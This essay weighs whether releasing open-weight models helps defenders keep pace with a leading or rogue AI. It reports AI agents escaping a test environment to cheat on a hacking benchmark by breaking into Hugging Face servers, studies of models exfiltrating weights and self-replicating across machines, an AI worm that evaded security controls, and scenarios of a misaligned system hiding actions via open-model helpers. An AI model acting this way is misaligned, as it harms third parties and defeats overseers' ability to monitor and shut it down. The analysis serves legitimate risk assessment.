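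These estimates change how to interpret AISI's results. The institute measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, while progress was still at the old pace. The later lag of four to seven months falls mostly after the speed-up. Converting the later lag into months of progress at the old pace makes the two comparable.

| Pace of the leader compared with the old pace | A lag of 6 months equals | A lag of 4 to 7 months equals |
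|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 6.6 old months | 4.4 to 7.7 old months |
| 1.4 times | 8.4 old months | 5.6 to 9.8 old months |
| 2 times | 12 old months | 8 to 14 old months |
| 2.9 times | 17.4 old months | 11.6 to 20.3 old months |

At 1.1 times the old pace of progress, open models have moved closer to the leader. At 1.4 times, they are about as far behind as they were in 2025, and at twice the old pace they are further behind, even though the lag in months has shrunk. This conversion is rough because METR did not measure hacking separately, but it shows that a shorter lag is not by itself good evidence of a smaller advantage.

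Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, and that the length of the tasks closed models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, doubles every 5.5 months. On these figures, the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). If closed models' task length doubled every 2.75 months instead, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long (2^(4.4/2.75) ≈ 3.0).

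However, Mozilla also estimates that open models double their task length every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones, and would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued. That would make the hedge more effective, but the comparison probably misses much of the recent acceleration because Mozilla could not include Anthropic's internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at the company's public models can argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The speed-up becomes clear once the internal models are included.

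### How long a release keeps others level

Suppose a leader published its best model and then kept improving at twice the old pace. After half a year, people who could only run the published model would again be behind by as much progress as used to take 12 months. For them to stay level, the leader would have to keep publishing, and it could stop at any time.

A rival laboratory could use the published model to speed up its own research, as the leader does. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, so access to the same assistance should be valuable, but how valuable depends on computing power. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers improve models by thinking of ideas and then testing them, and that AI speeds up the thinking much more than it increases the supply of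 chips for the tests. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that AI may have to speed up the researchers' own work about tenfold to double the overall pace.

In the simplest version of this reasoning, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate at which a laboratory finds improvements is proportional to √(labour × computing power). Suppose AI does nearly all the labour, and a rival has the leader's model but only a fifth as many chips. The rival can run a fifth as many AI researchers and a fifth as many experiments, so it finds improvements at √(1/5 × 1/5), or one fifth, of the leader's rate. The formula leaves out followers' ability to copy ideas that others have already tested, which may be why the lag in months has stayed so short. Even so, the weights alone would not let the rival keep up.

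### The hardware a large model needs

Alexander's point that downloaders cannot afford to train a frontier model also applies, less strongly, to running one. Amazon Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses only 55 billion of them for each token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the computer still has to keep all 1.1 trillion in memory.

At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a common format, Ergo takes up 2.2 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 16 of them. Compressing each parameter to four bits loses some quality but reduces the weights to 550 gigabytes, which just fit on four H200s. Running the model takes additional memory. The compressed weights would need 18 of the best consumer graphics cards, which have 32 gigabytes each.

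A university, a bank or a hospital group can afford that much hardware, or rent it by the hour. One set of weights in memory can also be used for many tasks at once, so a single server can run a fair number of agents, which may be plenty to defend one organisation. Individuals mostly have to use smaller models, which are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 result that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. The lag for someone with a gaming computer may therefore be closer to a year than to three months.

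AISI's study gives some costs for using rented models. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. On tasks that both models in a comparison solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

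With $1 million, defenders could buy about 21,700 runs with GLM-5.2 and about 11,800 with either version of Opus. They could buy about 840,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it did not get as far into the network as GLM-5.2. Low prices make up for some of the leader's advantage in chips, because a cheaper model usually needs less computing power for each task, so the same machines can run more copies. The leader benefits less from this than others if its own best model is expensive to run.

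But the prices are from a normal market, in which a few thousand extra runs make no difference to the supply. In an emergency, every bank and ministry would want to run defensive agents in the same week, and new data centres could not be built in time, so it would matter who already had the chips. A handful of companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, own a large share of the world's AI chips. Google and Meta also develop leading models, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from such companies.

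A cloud provider that noticed something wrong could cut off the machines it rents to a developer without needing anyone's weights. But most people who run open models at scale rent from the same few providers, so whoever controlled or deceived those companies could cut off the defenders too. Owning hardware is safer in this respect, though few organisations own much of it.

Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary people do. The figure is loose, and it compares companies with individual customers. The more relevant comparison is between the leader and everyone who might resist it, including other laboratories and governments.

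### One million copies against 200,000

Suppose the leader has enough chips to run 1,000,000 copies of an advanced model at once, each on its own task, and everyone else together can run 200,000. These invented numbers help show which part of the leader's advantage a release can remove.

Before any release, the leader has a better model as well as a five-to-one advantage in chips. Suppose one copy of its model does as much as four copies of the best model available to others. The leader's total advantage is then 5 × 4, or 20 to one. If the leader publishes its best model, others can match its quality, and the advantage falls to five to one. If a follower publishes a model slightly better than the existing open ones, so that three copies do as much as one of the leader's, the advantage falls to 15 to one. No release can bring it below five to one, because the leader still has more chips.

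This multiplication assumes that more copies of a weaker model can replace a stronger one, which is not always true. On AISI's 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the closed models GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole attack. If no copy of the weaker model can get past a certain step, adding more copies makes little difference, and a release that closes the gap in quality is worth more than the simple ratio suggests.

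The leader can also download whatever anyone publishes. It can use a cheap open model for routine work and save its best one for harder problems. More importantly, it can study the model its opponents rely on, find inputs that make it fail, and practise against it in private. Its opponents cannot practise against a model the leader keeps secret. They are at the greatest disadvantage when they all use the same open model.

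Some of the 200,000 copies would be about as capable without the release. If rival laboratories run 150,000 of them and already have models about as good as the published one, the release improves only the other 50,000. Most commonly, a follower publishes its model, which helps only people without a better model of their own, and they tend to have the fewest chips. Most of the 200,000 copies would also be busy with other work, such as writing software or answering customers, when a takeover attempt began. So would most of the leader's million copies, and a system trying to avoid notice might have to leave them doing that work.

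### Whether defenders need as many copies

Supporters of open weights can reply that five to one is not a losing ratio if defence takes far fewer copies than attack. When one copy finds and fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the fix is protected from attacks that use that flaw, however many copies are attacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar argument from Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

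In the example, 200,000 defending copies would be enough if each could hold off five attacking copies of the same quality. If the attackers' model were three times as good, each defending copy would have to hold off the equivalent of 15. Either ratio might be realistic for a flaw that a repair removes for good. But a defender has to protect every important system, while an attacker can concentrate on one. At a hospital with old equipment and nobody free to install repairs, a defending copy may well be unable to hold off even one attacking copy of the same quality.

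Papadatos, a critic of such releases whom The Next Web also quotes, calls Delangue's claim overstated and says attackers move faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own. If that is the main difficulty, a better model or more chips would help the hospital only as far as its staff could act on what the model found.

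## Whether open models help defenders keep pace with a rogue system

In July 2026, AI agents that nobody had told to attack anyone broke into Hugging Face, and its staff used GLM-5.2, a model they had downloaded, to work out what the agents had done. The breach is the closest thing yet to a real test of open models as a defence, and the company came through it well. Whether others could do the same against a system trying to take over depends on what they have to protect and how quickly they can repair it.

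### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents came from OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. According to OpenAI's later technical report, two models took part in the intrusion: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full abilities, and relied on a closed test environment to keep them off the internet.

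The agents got out on 8 July, looking for a way to cheat on the tasks. Nearly all the tasks they discussed in notes to one another were among the 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the industry, might have the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, read some internal data and copied four private collections of code. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

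Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading models through paid interfaces. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. They used it to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

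When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's staff made the connection only on 20 July, after a separate alarm led them to Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. They had missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when they traced a warning to agents taking the same test and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

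So the victim had found the intrusion and understood much of it before the developer knew that its own models were responsible. This is a good reason to want capable defenders outside the leading companies, though those defenders might not need open weights.

### What the open model contributed

GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking, and the research model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to analyse the logs, because reading the record of an attack is easier than carrying one out. A weaker model can therefore help with parts of a defence even if it could never match the attacker's abilities. Because the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, no provider could refuse the work, and the stolen passwords in the logs never left the company's systems.

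But GLM-5.2 did not catch the intruders or remove them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, says the company used the model to detect the attack as well as to understand it, but the company mentions using it only for the analysis. Hugging Face's staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the passwords. The analysis probably sped this up, since they had to know what the intruders had touched. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen passwords that OpenAI had found, the company had already replaced two of them.

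The agents were also an unusually easy rogue system to defend against, because they were only trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to trick the programs that graded them, but found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A system seeking lasting control would have strong reasons to hide from people, keep some of its access for later and interfere with the defenders' own AI. Delangue, Hugging Face's head, told Forlini that his company had won more easily because it caught the attack before the humans behind it got involved. But no humans were behind it, and the defence may have been easier because the agents were not trying to do anything more to Hugging Face.

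Vetted access, in which a developer lets selected defenders use an unpublished model, might have worked as well. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the incident. With a similar arrangement beforehand, Hugging Face's staff could have used a stronger model than GLM-5.2 without the refusals. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) finds it infuriating that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's models to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's models. He thinks that limits meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect. This is a strong argument against refusing to help investigators, but a developer can help them without publishing its models' weights.

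Open weights would have had a clearer advantage if OpenAI's systems had been hostile. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's hosted models for the analysis, it would have sent detailed information about its defence and a list of stolen passwords to the company whose agents had stolen them. This would have done little harm in July, because OpenAI was trying to help once it understood what had happened, but it could have been disastrous if a rogue system had controlled OpenAI's computers. A defender with access to several companies' models would be less exposed, but only if it guessed correctly which company to avoid. Hugging Face could not have done so, because it did not yet know where the attack came from.

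### When more effort on both sides helps the defender

A release usually gives better tools to both attackers and defenders, so its effect depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether the added capability helps attackers or defenders more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in simple models of land invasions and of hacking, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

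In the invasion case, a wall along half a border is worth much less than half of a complete wall, because the attacker can go round it. France's Maginot Line did not cover the border with Belgium, and the German army exploited that gap in 1940. As both sides add forces, the attacker gets better at exploiting gaps until the defender has enough forces to close them all.

In the hacking model, a system has *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, and each flaw the defender finds becomes useless to the attacker. The attacker is left with an average of *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. With ten flaws and equal effort, this average rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to zero when each finds all ten.

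The model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If they repair only a fraction *f* of those flaws, the attacker is left with *A* × (*N* − *fD*)/*N*. Repairing only half leaves the attacker with many more flaws than repairing all of them.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
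| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |

If both sides put in equal effort, the attacker's number peaks when each side has found *N*/(2*f*) flaws. If *f* is one half or less, neither side can find enough flaws to get past that peak. In that case, better tools for everyone always help the attacker and never lead to the second stage, in which they favour defence.

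Releasing a follower's model can improve the defence against a leading system while making ordinary crime worse. A leading system that already has a stronger model gains little from the release, while defenders may gain a lot. Suppose the leading system can find eight of ten flaws, and the release raises the number that defenders find and repair from two to four. The system is then left with an average of 4.8 usable flaws instead of 6.4. But if the same release lets a criminal gang find three flaws instead of one, the gang's average number of usable flaws rises from 0.8 to 1.8.

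Even the better defence may not be enough. If an attacker has found eight of ten flaws and the defenders have repaired only four, the attacker has at least four ways in, and it may need only one. If the defenders had repaired nine, the attacker would still have an 80% chance of knowing the tenth. Repairing some of the flaws makes an attack take more time and resources, but defenders have to repair almost all of them before they can expect to keep out an attacker this strong.

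Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that the defender gains if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Criminals and defenders probably would if they ran the same open model. But the leading system might find flaws that no open model can, so defenders could repair every flaw their tools found and still be vulnerable. The later, defensive stage also requires defenders to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

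In some conflicts, growth on both sides never starts to favor the defender. If a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 20% of interceptors fail, two missiles out of ten get through, and 20 out of 100. More weapons on both sides therefore mean more hits. The defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work, so we can infer little about biology from their result for software.

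### Software: flaws found, repaired and exploited

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects software security to strongly favour defence in the long run. If everyone can use excellent tools for finding flaws, developers will run them on each program before releasing it, leaving attackers little to exploit. He admits that most experts are less optimistic. He also accepts that, in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent flaw-finder would find many flaws, which is an argument for making such tools widely available.

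OpenAI made a similar argument after the intrusion. It suggested that advanced models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). So far defenders have been much better at finding weaknesses early than at repairing them quickly.

The best figures come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview to defenders. Defenders found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic: Mythos finds more than 10,000 software flaws in first month*. Large companies could act on them quickly. Anthropic wrote that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster. Anthropic also scanned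 more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which have far fewer people to fix flaws.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what happens to the software flaws its models find. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted about 26,000 findings, of which 202 were marked as fixed and another 2,096 had been reported to the software's maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. Fewer than one finding in ten had reached a maintainer.

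Confirmed repairs cover only about 9% of the flaws in these two groups, far below the half that the model above requires, though maintainers may have made some repairs that aren't recorded in the ledger. VulnCheck attributes the delay to the human work of checking each finding, coordinating with the maintainer and making the repair. Publishing another model that finds flaws would lengthen the queue. A published model would help more if it could write repairs that a busy maintainer could accept after a brief check.

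Attackers are known to exploit only a small percentage of recorded software flaws. Most flaws are in software that few people use, or are too hard to exploit to be worth an attacker's time, so defenders can manage without repairing every flaw. But if attackers continue to exploit 1% of recorded flaws, for example, and AI doubles the number recorded in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited rises from 500 to 1,000. A rogue system running a million copies of itself might also exploit flaws that human criminals ignore.

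Many of the organisations most at risk have the least to spend on defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps defenders only if companies invest, and that attackers gain if they invest and a company does nothing. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them fully in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. An attacker can keep retrying with an agent that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital cannot let such an agent change its patient records system.

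### Biology: slow defence and bodies nobody can patch

The main reason to treat biology separately is that nobody can protect millions of people overnight the way software companies can patch millions of machines. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei raised this problem and disputed the open-weights letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

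Amodei, whose company sells closed models, presents this as a worry for testing to settle, but others share it. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that a better model might not save the defenders, because even a very capable system for predicting protein structure might not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker one. A stronger defending model can at least find the same flaw an attacker finds in software, whereas a biological attack may have no quick cure.

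Buterin replies that people could make infection harder in general, without needing a cure for each new disease. He was responding to the scenario *AI 2027*. In one version of it, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread quietly. He suggests filtering air and disinfecting it with ultraviolet light, continuously testing people and the environment, and strengthening immune systems. He roughly guesses that cleaner air might reduce the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold, immediate warnings to infected people 3-fold, and stronger immunity 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would stop even measles.

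That result depends on nearly complete coverage. If only half of all infections happen in places with better air, the fourfold reduction there cuts total spread by a factor of 1.6, and the combined reduction falls from 18-fold to about sevenfold. Most of the world's buildings would need filters and tests, and shortages of factories, money and installers would limit progress more than lack of access to a model.

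Open weights seem to add little to biological defence, because the laboratories that design vaccines or watch for new diseases are few enough for a developer to give them access individually. A misaligned leading system would already have whatever dangerous knowledge a release contained, but publishing the weights could give that knowledge to many other people. Anyone assessing a release should look at the model's biological abilities separately, because a model that improves defence against hacking could weaken defence against biological threats.

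### Whether a slightly weaker AI is close enough

Buterin objects more broadly that in *AI 2027* the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences hardly change. If the strongest AI could cover the world in factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest could at least put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. The defenders would not have to win outright, because an AI that was already powerful and comfortable might not attack if there was a good chance that the attack would partly fail.

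He sets three conditions for this. Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security. The leading AI must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare a defence. To meet the last condition, he proposes that people have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. Open weights would help here, since the leading AI could not secretly change a copy on somebody else's computer. He concludes that opposition to open weights is risky, because defence becomes hopeless mainly when one actor gets far ahead. But he does not think that making AI more powerful is good just because the developer publishes the weights.

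Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that opposing open source is risky, but doubted that the second-best AI would be close enough. Progress in his scenario is so fast that he thought a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. He would have been more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one had an AI that was not misaligned. Open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, so if Kokotajlo is right, they would probably arrive too late.

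Tom Davidson replied that he thought six months would be fine, because both a takeover and the defences against one would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Neither he nor the person he was answering offered data. Davidson's answer is convincing if the attacker needs factories and robots before it can do without people, since defenders can build during the same years, but less so if the attack needs only some stolen passwords or a small laboratory.

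In the same discussion, Abram Demski also worried that people would be relying on AI to develop the defences. If all the best systems were working together against them, those systems could quietly fail to deliver or deliver something faulty. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of the 50 best defensive projects and checking whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo expected people to argue endlessly about whether an omission was suspicious. A capable open model from another developer could help modestly by providing one more list for comparison, even if it did not match the leading model at everything.

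Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI optimism, asked why, before AI-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it. The technology was available, but people did not turn it into a defence in time. This is a serious difficulty for Buterin's argument, which shows that the second-best AI could protect people but gives less reason to think that anyone would use it early enough.

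Well-behaved AIs also have to respect limits that a rogue system can ignore. Steven Byrnes discussed defence against out-of-control AI in a 2022 essay, and a later forum post, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, discusses it in detail. A defensive AI belongs to a person or organisation that has to obey the law, so it cannot break into other people's servers to chase an attacker or hire helpers with stolen money. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own machines, but it had no right to enter OpenAI's to stop them. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that it had dealt with the intrusion, agents were still gaining new powers inside OpenAI's systems.

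The same post acknowledges that lawful defenders also have advantages, including public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Once OpenAI's staff understood what had happened, they stopped the test within hours. Defenders may benefit most from the help of someone with the authority to switch the attacker off, which downloading more copies of a model cannot provide.

The post also argues that if an attacker can take over by winning in one field alone, a defence that holds everywhere else still fails. If the defence has an independent 90% chance of holding in each of four such fields, it has only a 66% chance of holding in all of them (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). But there may be few fields where winning is enough for a takeover. An AI that released a deadly virus would still need working power stations and chip factories, which people currently run. Similarly, cannons made castles nearly useless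 but did not make every war easy for the attacker.

### What to ask about the defenders

Anyone who proposes releasing a model to help defenders should be able to name them. Microsoft and Oracle already have closed models that are better than most models anyone might publish. The defenders who would gain are those the leading companies have not admitted to their programmes, such as a small software project, a foreign ministry or, until July, Hugging Face. If the only defenders named could get a better model by asking, the release adds little protection.

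The named defenders also need to be able to run the model. Hugging Face had its own servers and skilled staff, so its experience is a poor guide to what a water company could manage. A reader of its disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model, small enough for an ordinary organisation to run, would have been any use on the same logs. Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 itself would run on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers. That may be true, but it only helps organisations that already have them. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model, check it and have it ready before an incident. An assessor should count the organisations that have done this, or have the staff and money to do it soon.

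Keeping pace also depends on how quickly defenders get from the first warning to a working repair. The agents spread from one Hugging Face server to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, over a weekend. A better model would not have fixed the slow alerts. The company has since changed them so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

Suppose an organisation needs six hours to notice an attack, three days to analyse it and ten days to repair the damage. A model that cuts the analysis to six hours reduces the total by roughly a fifth, from about 13 days to ten and a half. If repairs took only 12 hours, the same model would cut the total from nearly four days to one. An assessor can ask the likely users of a release for these three times. Most security teams can estimate them from their last serious incident.

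## How many uncontrolled agents a release adds

Releasing a better model to defenders also gives it to people who might deliberately let it run on its own, and some copies may end up under nobody's control. In 2026 two research groups showed that open models can power agents that break into poorly protected machines and copy themselves there. Neither group showed that such agents would last on the real internet, and there seems to be no publicly known case of one doing so. The number of uncontrolled agents a release would add depends on who or what would launch them, how well they would spread, and which models anyone can already download.

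### From a published model to an uncontrolled agent

The simplest way for a release to add an uncontrolled agent starts with someone downloading the model, removing its safeguards and telling it to spread. If that person cannot stop the agent, it is uncontrolled, whatever they meant it to do. People have already lost control of worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers across a network. The makers of NotPetya, a 2017 worm, designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it did severe harm around the world. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the cost at about $10 billion.

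It takes only one willing person to set an uncontrolled agent loose. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected anything from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years. Halstead and Righetti expect many people to try again if AI makes such attacks easy.

A misaligned model could also escape from a user who meant no harm. While doing an ordinary job, a downloaded model could copy itself to a machine the user does not know about. It would have to be inclined to copy itself as well as able to. The evidence of inclination comes mostly from staged tests, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. In one, more than half of the models tried to replicate when researchers put them under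 pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% without that training. There is little sign that models copy themselves unprompted. Britain's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although the success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

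In the remaining route, a misaligned closed system running on its developer's computers uses a published model to act where the developer cannot see. To steal its own weights, the closed system would have to get past the company's security and then find enough specialised hardware to run on. It is much easier to install a published model on an outside machine and give it instructions. The published model would be weaker than the closed system and might not share its aims, but it would keep running after the developer switched the closed system off, and the developer's logs would not record what it did.

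### Models that copy themselves to other machines

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and their colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a test of whether a model could carry out the whole process without help. An agent on one machine had to break into a second, which ran a web application with a single deliberate flaw. It then had to gain full control of that machine, transfer a model and the software needed to run it, and start the model. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

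The open models copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model that did the hacking | Model it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
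| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate over all runs was only 7%. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27% of all runs. The rates without refusals are the right ones for judging what a determined person could do, because such a person would remove the model's tendency to refuse. They probably overstate the danger from a model whose safeguards are still in place.

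The result for Opus 4.6 is direct evidence that a closed model can install an open one as its helper, though researchers had told it to do so. The success rate for this task rose from 6% to 81% over three versions of Opus released within nine months. In some successful runs, the agent worked out that the weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. A closed system can therefore get its helper's weights from a public site, without having a copy of its own.

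From then on, the helper has to rely on its own ability. Opus 4.6 installed working copies in 81% of runs, but Qwen3.5-122B did so in only 19%. When Air and colleagues started new runs from machines that earlier copies had taken over, Qwen's success rate was 9% against a second target and 6% against a third. A closed system could plant many helpers itself, but they would spread much more slowly if the developer shut it down.

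The researchers also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. Without human intervention, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time. This shows that such a chain can happen outside a single laboratory's computers, though it was one demonstration on machines the researchers had prepared.

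Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model more than four times its size. With so few runs, the difference may be chance, and Qwen3.6-27B is also newer and had different supporting software. But even equal performance would matter, because the smaller model runs on one data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, while the larger one needs two chips that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

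*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Toronto, examined how far such an agent might spread through a whole network. The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into the network and left it alone for seven days. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single chip.

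An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by fixing the flaws it uses. This worm examined each machine and devised an attack for it. In an average run, it gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also broke into three machines whose flaws had become public only after the model's training ended, because it could read about them in security advisories.

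Guan and colleagues report that the agent broke in on only 44% of attempts. When it failed, it had usually chosen a sensible attack but made a mistake in the code. Every new copy could try again on the remaining machines. If attempts succeeded independently 44% of the time, four of them would give about a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.56⁴ ≈ 0.90). Real attempts on the same machine are not independent, but retrying clearly helped.

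Most of the infected machines did not run the model. Only five of the 33 were set up as machines with suitable chips, and agents on the others sent their queries to machines that could run it. A worm can therefore occupy cheap devices that could never run a language model. Defenders can look first for the few machines with suitable chips. If they isolated those and cut the network off from any outside ones the worm was using, the remaining agents could no longer plan attacks.

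The model was poor at installing its own software, so the researchers wrote tools to do most of the installation. With these tools, it copied itself to 88% of the machines it had broken into. In a separate test that included setting up the model on a new chip, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, or about 69%.

Installation was also where Palisade's agents most often failed. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but only 19% of runs ended with a working copy. If similar tools let it finish 69% of the time after breaking in, its overall rate would be about 44% (0.64 × 0.69). This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different models and machines. But anyone can write better tools for a public model, so a test on release day does not show how dangerous the model may eventually become.

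Guan and colleagues also saw the agent rewrite its own code several times after failures, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine it was using. They therefore enforced the limits on its spread from outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not change them. If a criminal relied on a stop command inside the program, the agent might remove it.

### What the tests leave out

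Every machine in these experiments had at least one flaw that the agent could use, and none had active defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to be much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's web applications also stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack.

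On the internet, an agent would have to find its own targets. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips, which only a small fraction of servers have. That obstacle may shrink as small models improve. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reports experiments in which cheap TV boxes ran capable AI models. Anthropic's security researchers think worms built on small models may soon be able to spread across poorly secured devices like these.

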